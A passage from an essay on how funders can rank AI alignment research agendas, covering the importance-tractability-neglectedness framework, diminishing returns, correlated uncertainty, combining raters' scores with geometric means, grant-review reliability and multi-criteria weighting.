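Some effort also goes uncounted because it has another aim. Ordinary biomedical research probably accounts for most progress against ageing, though few of the researchers would say they study ageing. 80,000 Hours counts only deliberate effort under neglectedness. It accounts for indirect effort by lowering tractability, on the grounds that doubling the deliberate effort then achieves less. An AI company that trains a product to follow instructions better may likewise be advancing an alignment agenda, and a rater who doesn't lower the agenda's tractability score to reflect this will overrate the agenda.

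### Counting crowding twice

Tractability is the share of a problem solved by a *proportional* increase in effort. If a rater thinks instead about a fixed sum, such as $1 million, she has already taken crowding into account, because $1 million is a much larger proportional increase for a small field than for a large one.

Suppose two fields are equally important and would make equal progress if their budgets doubled, but one spends $10 million a year and the other $100 million. An extra $1 million does roughly ten times as much in the smaller field. A rater who records this difference under tractability and then multiplies by neglectedness counts it twice, and concludes that the smaller field is a hundred times better.

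The tractability question in the 2025 survey of 105 research areas named a fixed sum of money. The survey's product of importance and tractability therefore has the right factors for good done per dollar, though not the right scales, even without a question about neglectedness. With tractability defined this way, adding a neglectedness rating would have made the ranking worse.

In *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, Wiebe (2019) proposes defining tractability directly as the share of the problem solved per dollar. Crowdedness, Wiebe's term for the present level of resources, then helps to estimate tractability but is not a factor in the product. Either definition works, as long as the form states which one raters should use.

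### The next doubling and the next dollar

Most funders can't double a field's spending, so they mostly need to know how much progress the next dollar will produce. The rubric divides the progress from a doubling by its cost, which gives the average progress per dollar over the whole doubling. With diminishing returns, the next dollar produces more than this average. If progress grows with the logarithm of spending, it produces about 1.44 times as much (1/ln 2). This factor is the same for every problem, so it doesn't change the ranking.

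*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) points out that the product of the three ratios equals good done per dollar whatever the shape of the returns. Logarithmic returns follow only if importance and tractability stay constant while the field grows. In an overview of the 2014 work, Cotton-Barratt defends logarithmic returns as a first approximation for whole research fields, using examples and simple models of how such returns could arise.

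*Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but has modelled GiveWell's returns as diminishing more slowly, with an exponent of 0.375. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar does a tenth as much good in a field that is ten times larger but otherwise the same. With the 0.375 exponent it does 42 per cent as much, so a tenfold difference in spending changes the score by 0.75 points instead of 2. Raters will account for most of this difference if they estimate the effect of doubling spending separately for each agenda. If they instead give every agenda the same middling tractability, their ranking depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic.

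Work on some problems does good only if somebody solves them completely. Finm gives the example of a mathematical theorem, where 99 of the 100 steps in a proof are worth far less than all 100, and suggests that open questions in AI alignment may be similar. Suppose that a solution will cost between $1 million and $10 billion, with every order of magnitude equally likely, and that others will spend $100 million before the solution is needed. Adding $10 million raises the chance of success by log₁₀(1.1)/4, or about 1 percentage point, where 4 is the number of orders of magnitude in the range. If the range were only $10 million to $1 billion, the increase would be about 2 points.

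A single best guess of the cost can mislead in either direction. Somebody who assumes the solution costs exactly $105 million will think the extra $10 million guarantees success, while somebody who assumes $120 million will think it is useless. Finm mainly worries about the first error, but Cotton-Barratt replied that the second happens too. Cotton-Barratt also notes that extra effort often brings forward a solution that others would have found later. In that case, importance should be the value of having it sooner. For alignment research, the full value may still be at stake if the solution has to arrive before a particular AI system does.

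The ratios work for all-or-nothing problems if "share solved" means the chance of solving the whole problem. 80,000 Hours scores a 10 per cent chance of a complete solution the same as guaranteed progress of 10 per cent. For the theorem, this definition is much better than the share of steps completed.

### Why estimate three numbers to get one?

One objection is that the intermediate quantities seem unnecessary, since anyone who knows all three ratios already knows the good done per dollar. The sizes of these quantities don't affect the product, because anything in the numerator of one ratio and the denominator of another would cancel just as well. A funder who can estimate directly what $1 million would achieve doesn't need to know the size of the whole problem or what everybody else is spending.

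This objection is right when direct estimates exist, and 80,000 Hours agrees with much of it. The organisation calls direct comparison of cost-effectiveness a sensible approach for health programmes with a common outcome, such as years of healthy life. It gives original research as an example of work where such estimates are extremely hard, because nobody knows how long a discovery will take.

For an alignment agenda, estimating the factors separately can be easier than estimating good done per dollar directly. Hardly anyone has a useful intuition about how much existential risk $1,000 of interpretability research removes. People can discuss more sensibly what a complete success would be worth, how much further the field would get with twice as many researchers, and how many researchers it has. They can also check each answer separately. The second estimate is the weakest because it still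 requires judging how much more work would help, which is close to the original question.

A funder can compromise by calculating only what can be measured and judging the rest. She first divides each problem's size by the resources it receives, then judges whether other things that affect progress, such as political opposition, differ enough to change the ranking. Oehlsen uses a similar ratio for lead poisoning. The world loses about 22 million years of healthy life to lead annually, and donors were spending roughly $10 million a year on it, or 45 cents per healthy year lost. They were spending about a hundred times more per healthy year lost to malaria or tuberculosis. Oehlsen says that tractability can't be inferred from the ratio, which only suggests that donors may have overlooked cheap opportunities.

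This method will often fail to rank two agendas, which seems right when nobody knows how tractable they are. Using the ratio also means assuming that a crowded field has worse opportunities left. But returns can rise for a while if a new field first has to build tools or work out which questions are worth asking. Earlier researchers may also have picked their topics for bad reasons and missed the best ones. 80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm across a whole problem area, even if returns sometimes increase within an organisation. For cases where returns don't diminish, the philosophers MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder replaced neglectedness with "leverage". According to the EA Forum entry, leverage describes how work already under way affects the value of more work, so it can be high in a crowded field.

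I would expect new alignment agendas to be among the exceptions more often than global health programmes.

### Uncertain factors that move together

Few people can give a single figure for importance or tractability. They may average over the possibilities for each factor and then multiply the averages, but this is correct only if the factors are uncorrelated. In general,

expected (*I* × *T*) = expected *I* × expected *T* + covariance of *I* and *T*

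where the covariance is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

In an example from Finm, a box contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 but has a less than 0.1 per cent chance of being solved, and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of success is about one half, which multiply to about $250. But the box is worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the nearly impossible puzzle. On the logarithmic rubric, this error would be almost 5 points, enough to rank a clearly worse option well above a better one.

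Alignment research could have the same structure. If aligning AI is very difficult, solving it is especially valuable, because developers won't do it by accident, but doubling the effort also achieves less. Suppose that completing an agenda would remove either 1 or 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk, each equally likely, and that doubling the effort would complete either 10 or 1 per cent of the agenda, also equally likely. The averages are 0.55 percentage points and 5.5 per cent, regardless of how the two factors are related.

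| Relation between the factors | Expected effect of a doubling, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| High importance always comes with low tractability | 0.010 |
| Unrelated | 0.030 |
| High importance always comes with high tractability | 0.051 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.030 in every row, which is three times too high in the top row and too low in the bottom one. The rater can avoid this error by describing a few scenarios, multiplying the factors within each, and averaging the products.

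Averaging logarithmic scores causes a separate error. A rater who thinks tractability is equally likely to be 2 or 6 may write down 4, which stands for 1 per cent. But the two scores stand for 0.1 and 10 per cent, whose average is 5.05 per cent, a score of 5.4. Writing 4 understates expected progress fivefold, which penalises speculative agendas in particular. She should average the percentages first and then convert the result to a score.

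### Research that may do harm

Some safety research could make things worse. A better understanding of a model's inner workings may help its developer build a more powerful one, and a partial fix may persuade a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. People can also disagree about whether an effect is good or bad. 80,000 Hours uses economic growth as one of its measures of importance, but mentions that some people regard growth as harmful because it may speed up the invention of dangerous technologies.

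The ratios can accommodate harmful agendas. If completing an agenda would do net harm, its importance is negative, and so is the product. Greater tractability and neglectedness make the product more negative, as they should, because each dollar then does more to bring about the harm.

Rating forms and logarithmic scores can't record harm. A negative number has no logarithm, and even a score of 0 on the rubric stands for a small benefit. On the officer's form, the lowest importance score she can give a harmful agenda is 1. If that agenda is also easy and ignored, it scores 1 × 5 × 5 = 25, ahead of a useful agenda that scores 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.

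Correlation between importance and tractability makes this problem worse. Suppose a proposed technique has a 60 per cent chance of helping only with oversight. In that case, completing it would remove 1 percentage point of extinction risk, but each doubling would complete only 1 per cent of the work. Otherwise, the technique also makes models more capable, so completing it would add 1 point of risk, and each doubling would complete 10 per cent of the work because commercial researchers build on it. The average importance is a 0.2-point reduction in risk and the average tractability is 4.6 per cent, so multiplying them gives a reduction of about 0.009 points. The correct expected effect is 0.6 × 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.10 = −0.034, which is an increase in risk of 0.034 points. If the officer multiplies the averages, she will favour an agenda that she should avoid given her own beliefs.

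Raters should therefore estimate the chance and size of possible harm before anyone calculates a score. If there is serious doubt about whether an agenda would do good or harm, investigating that may be more useful than ranking the agenda.

### From world problems to research agendas

The framework's inventors wanted to compare problems like malaria and factory farming. GiveWell defined a cause partly by whether the people working in it are likely to interact and whether evaluating their work takes overlapping knowledge. By that definition, most of AI alignment is a single cause, and the officer is trying to rank research agendas within it.

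This makes her task easier in one way, because alignment agendas can all be measured by how much they reduce the same risk, and 80,000 Hours considers its rubric most robust when problems are measured the same way. If she has overestimated the total danger from AI threefold, she has probably done so for every agenda, and the error cancels when she compares them. She may reasonably trust score gaps smaller than the 4 points that 80,000 Hours asks for, though she would have to find out how much smaller.

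But the agendas overlap. In the officer's table, A would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk. Suppose completing B would deal with most of the same danger and leave only 0.1 points for A to remove. If others complete B, an extra $1 million for A removes 0.0005 points, no better than C. While the officer doesn't know whether B will be completed, A's importance is 0.5 minus 0.4 times the chance that it will be. An extra $1 million then removes more risk through A than the 0.0012 points it would remove through B only if that chance is below 65 per cent. (B's importance also depends on A, but less so if A is unlikely to be finished.) So the officer can't assess A's importance from a description of A alone.

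Agendas can also depend on one another. If a method for monitoring AI agents works only with a reliable test for deception, the value of each includes its contribution to their joint success. 80,000 Hours suggests counting such spillovers under importance. This is correct for deciding where the next dollar should go, but adding the two values together would count the joint success twice.

Neglectedness changes quickly in a small field. Critch expected interpretability to become far less neglected by 2030, and 80,000 Hours advises considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. An agenda with ten researchers today may have two hundred by the time a three-year grant ends, especially if it proves commercially useful. So the officer's $2 million for agenda A should be a forecast of spending over the life of the grant.

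## Collecting ratings and combining raters

The foundation officer now has factors that multiply to good done per dollar, but she still needs people who know the agendas to estimate them. If she sends out the old form with boxes from 1 to 5, each person may use the boxes differently. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) process for reviewing grant applications. They compared the scores and written critiques that 43 reviewers gave to 25 applications. The reviewers all had the same instructions, but they didn't agree on which applications were good, or on what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses deserved. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was self-consistent, but different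 reviewers converted weaknesses into points at different rates.

So the officer should ask about things whose size doesn't depend on how a rater likes to use a form.

### Quantities and probabilities

Whoever collects the ratings can replace "How neglected is this agenda?" with "How many people will work on it full-time next year?" For tractability, they can ask what share of the remaining work would get done if that number doubled. Both answers have a true zero, and the first can be checked against staff lists.

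Nobody can count the harm that an agenda would prevent, so she may have to ask for probabilities when collecting ratings of importance. The 2026 Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows one way. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. The study defined every level for ten kinds of harm. A catastrophe, for example, meant more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's answers and reasons and could revise their own. Of the 272 who took part, 214 finished all three rounds, and between 34 and 163 assessed each risk.

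The study also reports average severity on a scale from 1 to 5, but these averages hide differences in the estimated chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all averaged 3.49, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5, 16.6 and 21.0 per cent. False information averaged 3.44, with a chance of only 12.8 per cent. Unlike the severity averages, these probabilities can be meaningfully compared as ratios. The experts thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was about 1.7 times as likely as one from false information, although the 95 per cent intervals overlap slightly.

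With a probability for every level, anyone can calculate an expected loss by assigning a number of deaths or a sum of money to each level. MIT publishes the experts' probabilities for all 24 risks in an interactive chart. The two risks below and their death tolls are invented, but the levels come from the study.

| Level | Deaths assumed | Risk X | Risk Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | 0 | 20% | 5% |
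| 2, minor | 0 | 30% | 25% |
| 3, substantial | 10 | 30% | 45% |
| 4, severe | 10,000 | 15% | 24% |
| 5, catastrophic | 10 million | 5% | 1% |
| Average severity | | 2.55 | 2.91 |
| Expected deaths | | about 502,000 | about 102,000 |

Y has the higher average severity, but X has about five times as many expected deaths, nearly all of them from the 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe killed only a million people, X would still be about four times as bad.

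The definitions of the severity levels need as much care as the probabilities. In the study, a loss of $50 billion falls between two levels, because "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. The organisers also suspect that the levels don't match across kinds of harm. Permanent authoritarian rule is in the same level as a million deaths, but its severity may be closer to that of 100 million deaths. Two experts with the same beliefs could therefore give different answers if one was thinking about politics and the other about deaths.

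We also can't calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe from the probabilities of separate risks, because the organisers did not ask how far the risks overlap. On these figures, the chance must be at least 21.5 per cent, the probability of the most likely single risk. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, it would be 85 per cent.

The second set of probabilities, which assumed pragmatic measures against the risks, can't show how much a particular agenda would reduce them. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 17 to 7 per cent, for example, but each expert may have imagined different measures. The officer could instead ask each expert for two estimates of the chance of catastrophe, one if agenda A is completed and one if nobody works on it. The difference is A's importance in percentage points, which she can enter in her table.

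The experts may have overestimated these risks. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do, and the experts most worried about AI may have been the most eager to take part. Overestimates cancel out when comparing agendas only if they are the same for every risk, which is unlikely.

### Exchange rates

People can also value one thing directly in terms of another. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* describes how a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to value a list of goods. The unit was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS. Respondents could say, for example, that one new AI journalist was worth two new researchers, or half of one. Dollars would have been an awkward unit because the respondents managed very different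 sums. The blogger received 61 responses and kept 50, rejecting the rest mostly because the respondents had failed a comprehension check.

One item on the list was $1 million for a smart grantmaker with good values. The median answer implied $125,000 per researcher, or eight researchers for the million. The blogger rounded this to $100,000 and warned that the underlying estimates varied widely.

A common unit lets readers divide any two of the medians, and several did so in the comments. One commenter noticed that improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points was valued the same as $8.1 million in grants, 13 technical academics or 32.5 people making good explanatory videos, and thought this was far too low for a government with a $6 trillion budget that can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Someone replied that they mostly agreed, but that some apparently influential think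 tanks were asking for only $2 million to $5 million. Scores of 4 for policy and 3 for videos would not have prompted this useful discussion.

Commenters soon began arguing about definitions. The 5 points meant moving the expected quality of US policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible outcomes, by the respondent's own standards. One commenter had read it as a 5 per cent improvement on the government's present competence, and thought this would be easy because that competence was close to zero. Others asked whether "academic" included doctoral students, and whether a new researcher meant a year's work or a career. Another said that the description of an exceptional researcher fitted people whose impact differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. The blogger had also added two items partway through, so the earliest respondents never assigned values to them.

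The answers did contain some signal, though. Separating policy people from technical people, or giving experienced respondents more weight, made little difference. A commenter who analysed the data found that people who valued one kind of policy work highly tended to value other kinds highly too, and likewise for outreach and technical work.

An exchange rate measures how much raters value something, which can differ from what it costs. One commenter said adding a person to a MATS cohort costs only a fourth or fifth of $100,000, which makes the programme look like a bargain. Another replied that the survey had asked about a typical graduate, and the next person admitted would usually be weaker. To avoid the same mistake, the officer has to ask about the next researcher on agenda A, not the average one.

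If raters say how many years of work on one agenda are worth a year on another, their answers rank the agendas without any multiplication. Whoever collects the ratings can also check the answers for consistency. A rater who thinks a year of work on A is worth two on B, and a year on B is worth three on C, should say that a year on A is worth six on C. If the rater says three, the collector should ask which of the three answers the rater wants to change.

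### Averaging raters who use different units

Suppose two raters estimate, in "extra researchers", what $1 million would achieve in agendas A and B. Rater 1 pictures a veteran and rater 2 pictures a new graduate.

| | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, in veterans | 2 | 1 | A |
| Rater 2, in graduates | 3 | 5 | B |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.5 | 3 | B |
| Geometric mean | 2.45 | 2.24 | A |
| Rater 1, restated in graduates (ten to a veteran) | 20 | 10 | A |
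| New arithmetic mean | 11.5 | 7.5 | A |
| New geometric mean | 7.75 | 7.07 | A |

Rater 1's opinions have not changed, but the arithmetic mean now favours A instead of B because her larger numbers have more influence on the sum. The geometric mean, which for two raters is the square root of the product, favours A both times. Multiplying all of rater 1's numbers by *r* multiplies both geometric means by √*r*, which leaves their ratio unchanged. If the officer uses the geometric mean, the misunderstanding therefore doesn't affect her ranking, even if she never discovers it.

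Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, cite a theorem by Aczél and Saaty about combining judgements of the form "A is *x* times as good as B". It imposes three conditions on the combined ratio. If all the raters give the same ratio, the combined ratio should equal it. If they all double their ratios, the combined ratio should double. If they compare B with A instead, the combined ratio should become its reciprocal.

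The arithmetic mean violates the last condition. Suppose one rater thinks A is nine times as good as B and another thinks B is nine times as good as A. The arithmetic mean of 9 and 1/9 makes A about 4.6 times as good as B, but asking the question the other way round makes B 4.6 times as good as A. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. Among rules that add up or multiply a separate contribution from each rater, only the geometric mean meets all three conditions. (The median isn't a rule of that kind, but with an odd number of raters it meets them too.)

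The geometric mean works badly when some ratings are very small. If nine raters answer 100 and one answers 0, the geometric mean is 0, whereas the arithmetic mean is 90. Replacing the 0 with a tiny number doesn't help much, because the result depends on which one the officer picks. With 0.001 the geometric mean is about 32, and with 0.000001 it is about 16. She would do better to ask the tenth rater whether "0" means impossible or just very little.

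One rater's extreme ratio can also outweigh the majority's ratings. In an example from Forman and Peniwati, two people think the second option is twice as good as the first, while a third thinks the first is 99 times as good as the second. The geometric mean makes the first option 2.9 times as good as the second. The arithmetic mean would make it 33 times as good, and the median would make it half as good, matching the majority's rating.

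If all the raters share a unit, such as percentage points of risk, the argument from units no longer applies. Suppose one rater thinks completing agenda A would remove 1 point of risk, another thinks it would remove 0.01, and both say 0.2 for agenda B. A's arithmetic mean is 0.505, above B's 0.2, but its geometric mean is 0.1, half of B's. If the officer thinks one of A's raters is right and has no idea which, the expected benefit is 0.505 and A is better. If she thinks both are making rough guesses at the same quantity and tend to be too high or too low by some factor, the geometric mean is a more sensible estimate.

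Boxes from 1 to 5 don't suit either kind of mean, because renumbering them can change which agenda has the higher average. With an odd number of raters, the median rating stays in the same box however the boxes are numbered. An officer who has to use boxes can therefore use medians, provided her raters agree on what the boxes mean.

### Multiply first or average first?

When several raters score several factors, the officer can average the ratings for each factor and then multiply the averages, as O'Brien and colleagues did in the 2025 survey, or she can multiply each rater's ratings and then average the products. Here are two invented agendas, D and E, rated from 1 to 5.

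| | D: importance × tractability | E: importance × tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Rater 2 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Mean of the products | 5 | 6 |
| Product of the means | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 |

Both raters score E above D, yet multiplying their mean ratings puts D well ahead. One rater considers D vital but hopeless, and the other considers it easy but trivial. Averaging their ratings before multiplying gives D a score of 9, as if it were fairly important and fairly tractable, which neither rater believes.

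The gap between the two methods is the covariance of the ratings across raters. On a 1-to-5 form it can be as large as 4 points, as it is for D, but it is small when raters mostly agree. For agent oversight in the 2025 survey, the published variances limit the gap to about 0.42 if the same nine people answered both questions. A gap of that size would not move the area from 4th place if the other scores stayed the same. Areas whose raters disagreed more could move further, but only the survey team has the individual answers needed to check.

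Geometric means avoid the problem, because the geometric mean of the products always equals the product of the geometric means. For D and E, both methods then give 5 and 6. The two methods can still give different results when weighted scores are added instead of multiplied. Forman and Peniwati give an example with three criteria in which all three people prefer the same option overall, but the other option wins if their judgements on each criterion are combined first.

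They recommend combining the final results when each person is acting as an individual expert, and combining the separate judgements when the group is pooling what it knows. For research agendas, I see another reason to average each factor before multiplying, which is that the raters may know different things. If an engineer can judge tractability and a risk analyst can judge importance, the engineer's multiplied score includes a guess about importance. The officer should take each factor from the people who understand it. She must still ask whether they are imagining the same version of the agenda, or she may end up with another case like D.

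### How many raters are enough?

Funders' records of past grant reviews give a rough answer. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, all scored from 1 to 7. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several independent reviews raises it according to the formula

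reliability of the average = *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the reliability of one review and *k* is the number of reviews. The funders used between three and five reviews per application on average, which gave 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for "good", they would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers. If AI experts have a single-rater reliability of 0.2, the three-person averages in the 2025 survey would have a reliability of only 0.43.

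Stable differences between reviewers, such as harshness or leniency, accounted for only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and rescaling scores to remove them would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement came from how individual reviewers judged particular applications. The officer therefore can't expect geometric means or other corrections for personal scales to help much if her raters use a short form. These corrections matter more for open-ended estimates, where raters' units can differ more.

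Choosing better experts may not help either. Reviewers picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15 per cent more than average, perhaps because they saw more to argue about. Reviewers responsible for a thorough assessment disagreed about 6 per cent less. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and worked examples to help more, though still only modestly.

Low reliability can also mean that the applications were similar. The funder with the lowest reliability, the Dam Foundation, also had the smallest average disagreement between reviewers. Its applications received scores in such a narrow range that even small disagreements obscured the differences between applications. Agendas that differ tenfold in cost-effectiveness should be easier to separate, as long as the form lets raters record a tenfold difference.

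However, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found generally very high agreement between reviewers in a European fellowship and training programme. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review* later examined 50,727 proposals from the same family of grants, each with three reviewers. All three scores were within 10 points of each other for 25.3 per cent of proposals, and no two scores were that close for 12.0 per cent. Proposals with full agreement had higher final scores, averaging 85.1 against 70.3.

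In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application cleared a hypothetical funding threshold for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. A funder can therefore use such reviews to reject weak proposals with some confidence, but the reviews are less dependable for choosing among the strong proposals, which are the ones that get funded.

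Discussion makes members of a panel agree with each other, but it may not make them agree with other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. So the officer should collect independent estimates before any meeting, then use the meeting to check whether people understood the questions in the same way. Agreement in the last round of a Delphi study may also be limited to the people who took part.

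### Do the ratings predict anything?

Even perfectly reliable raters could all be wrong. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review which concluded that grant reviews at best weakly predict later research performance. The analysis *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* came to a similar conclusion.

AI research allows a more direct test, because researchers test many methods on the same benchmarks. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics. The specialists read descriptions of paired ideas and judged which of the two had worked better, for 45 pairs in all. Each group's majority vote was counted, and these votes were right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than tossing a coin. Using only the most accurate specialist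 on each topic, picked with hindsight, raised the overall figure to just 60.0 per cent.

The individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 69 per cent or so at which five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority.

Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for older papers. It got 64.4 per cent of the experts' 45 pairs right and 77 per cent of a full set of 1,585. It beat the experts by seven pairs on the small set, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. The larger set is better evidence that past results help predict later ones. Without the training, the models they tested did about as well as chance. The trained system also got 63.6 per cent right on a small set of unpublished ideas, which it could not have read about.

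*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) draws 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. A small model trained on most of them correctly predicted which idea did better in 77.1 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without special training. Sorting the pairs by difficulty left out those with nearly equal results, so the task is easier than choosing between two close candidates. Newer general-purpose models may do better than GPT-5 did.

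These systems predict which method will score higher on a known test. The officer could use one to judge whether a proposed monitoring technique will beat an existing one, which is relevant to tractability. No leaderboard records how much an agenda reduced the risk of catastrophe, so there is no comparable data for training a model to predict importance.

A funder can at least find out which raters are good at predicting results that can be checked later. When raters give their estimates for an agenda, she could also ask them for the probability that somebody will halve the rate of undetected sabotage on a named test within two years. She would have to record the test, the deadline and the current rate before giving out any money, and keep all the answers, including those from raters who thought it wouldn't happen.

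## Replacing the product with value functions and weights

Multiplying scores requires a true zero on every factor, and the foundation officer's form has none. Decision analysts usually avoid the problem by converting each rating into a value, weighting the values and adding them up. This additive value function is the main method of multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of techniques for choosing between options that differ in several ways. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British civil servants, explains it step by step.

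The guide has specialists judge how each option performs, and the people responsible for the decision judge what that performance is worth to them. A rating form combines these two jobs. So researchers can tell the officer which tractability box agenda A belongs in, but she has to decide how much better the next box is.

### Values, weights and totals

For each factor, the officer gives 0 to the worst level among her agendas and 100 to the best. She places the levels in between by comparing improvements. Suppose she thinks going from 2 to 3 on tractability is as big an improvement as going from 3 to 5. Level 3 then gets 50. On importance and neglectedness, she thinks going from 3 to 4 is one and a half times as big an improvement as going from 4 to 5, so level 4 gets 60.

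For a continuous measure such as headcount, she would look for the level whose value is halfway between the worst and the best, then do the same within each of the two resulting intervals. The curve this produces often flattens. In the guide's example of a crisis response service, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10.

Next, to set the weights, she imagines an agenda at the worst level on all three factors and asks which factor she would most like to raise to its best level. Suppose she values raising importance from 3 to 5 and raising tractability from 2 to 5 equally, and values raising neglectedness from 3 to 5 half as much. She scores these improvements 100, 100 and 50 and divides each by their sum, which gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Analysts call these swing weights because each reflects the value of a swing from a factor's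 worst level to its best.

| Agenda | Importance value | Tractability value | Neglectedness value | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 60 | 56 | 55 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 50 |

Renumbering the boxes on the form can't change these totals, because the officer uses the numbers only as names for the boxes. The values need only interval scales, because moving a factor's zero shifts every total equally, and she can offset a change in the factor's unit by adjusting its weight.

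The totals are also on an interval scale, so she can say that the gap between B and C in the first ranking is four times the gap between A and B. Because 0 means only "worst on this list", she can't say that A is 1.5 times as good as C, or divide each total by the agenda's cost.

The last step is to vary the weights. If the weight on tractability is *t*, A's total is 100 − 100*t*, B's is 60 − 10*t* and C's is 100*t*. A leads when *t* is below 4/9 (about 0.44), B leads between 4/9 and 6/11 (about 0.55), and C leads above 6/11. How she divides the remaining weight between importance and neglectedness doesn't affect the totals, because each agenda happens to have the same value on both.

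All three agendas can still come first, as they could when she recoded the boxes, but the ranking now depends on how she answers a question about research. Agenda A comes first if she values raising tractability from 2 to 5 less than four-fifths as much as raising both other factors from worst to best.

She should vary the values as well. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British Treasury's manual on public spending, has an example in which a small change in the weights puts option C ahead of option A, by 83 to 82.5. But the example first lists C's score on the first criterion as 40, then uses 80 in the calculations. With 40, A stays ahead under both sets of weights, by 82.5 to 75 after the change.

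### A weight is a rate of exchange

People often make the mistake of choosing weights by asking which factor matters most in general. The Treasury supplement gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should have very little weight.

For the same reason, the officer has to revise her weights when her list changes. Suppose she adds a fourth agenda with an importance of 1 and stretches the importance scale to fit it. Level 1 is now worth 0, and levels 3, 4 and 5 are worth 50, 80 and 100. If she keeps the first weights, A scores 60, B 64 and C 60, so B overtakes A even though she hasn't changed her mind about either. The swing from 3 to 5 is now worth 50 points instead of 100, so importance needs twice as much weight relative to the other factors. With the corrected weights of about 0.57, 0.29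 and 0.14, A scores 71, B 69 and C 57, and A ranks first again.

*Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) shows that a change of units has the same effect. In its example, a sustainability index treats 100 million euros of national income as compensation for losing one percentage point of protected species. In a country of a million people, that is 100 euros per person. If the index switches from total income to income per person, the ratio of the two weights must fall from 100 million to 100, even though the trade-off between income and species is the same.

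In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one factor makes up for a loss on another. Munda and Nardo find that most published indices use weights as measures of importance instead. They argue that anyone who wants weights to measure importance should use methods that do not let factors fully compensate for each other.

### When the officer can value each factor separately

The guide warns facilitators to watch for people who answer "it depends" when asked for a preference. That answer may mean the scores can't be added, because a sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two factors doesn't depend on the level of a third. This condition is called mutual preferential independence. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) gives the standard result that, for three or more factors, an additive value function exists if and only if the condition holds.

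An officer who meets the condition can still get the wrong sum. When she put tractability 3 halfway between 2 and 5, she compared the improvement from 2 to 3 with the improvement from 3 to 5 without considering importance. This shortcut also requires difference independence, which means that an improvement on one factor is worth the same whatever the levels of the other factors.

In Smith and Dyer's example, a person's true value for a life is its quality times the square root of its length times a term for consumption. Trade-offs between any two of these don't depend on the third, so an additive function, the sum of the three factors' logarithms, ranks lives the same way. But better health is worth more in a longer life, so difference independence fails. Asked for the midpoint between a quality of 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally say 0.6, while the additive function's midpoint is about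 0.447. An analyst who builds the additive function from the natural answers may rank the options wrongly.

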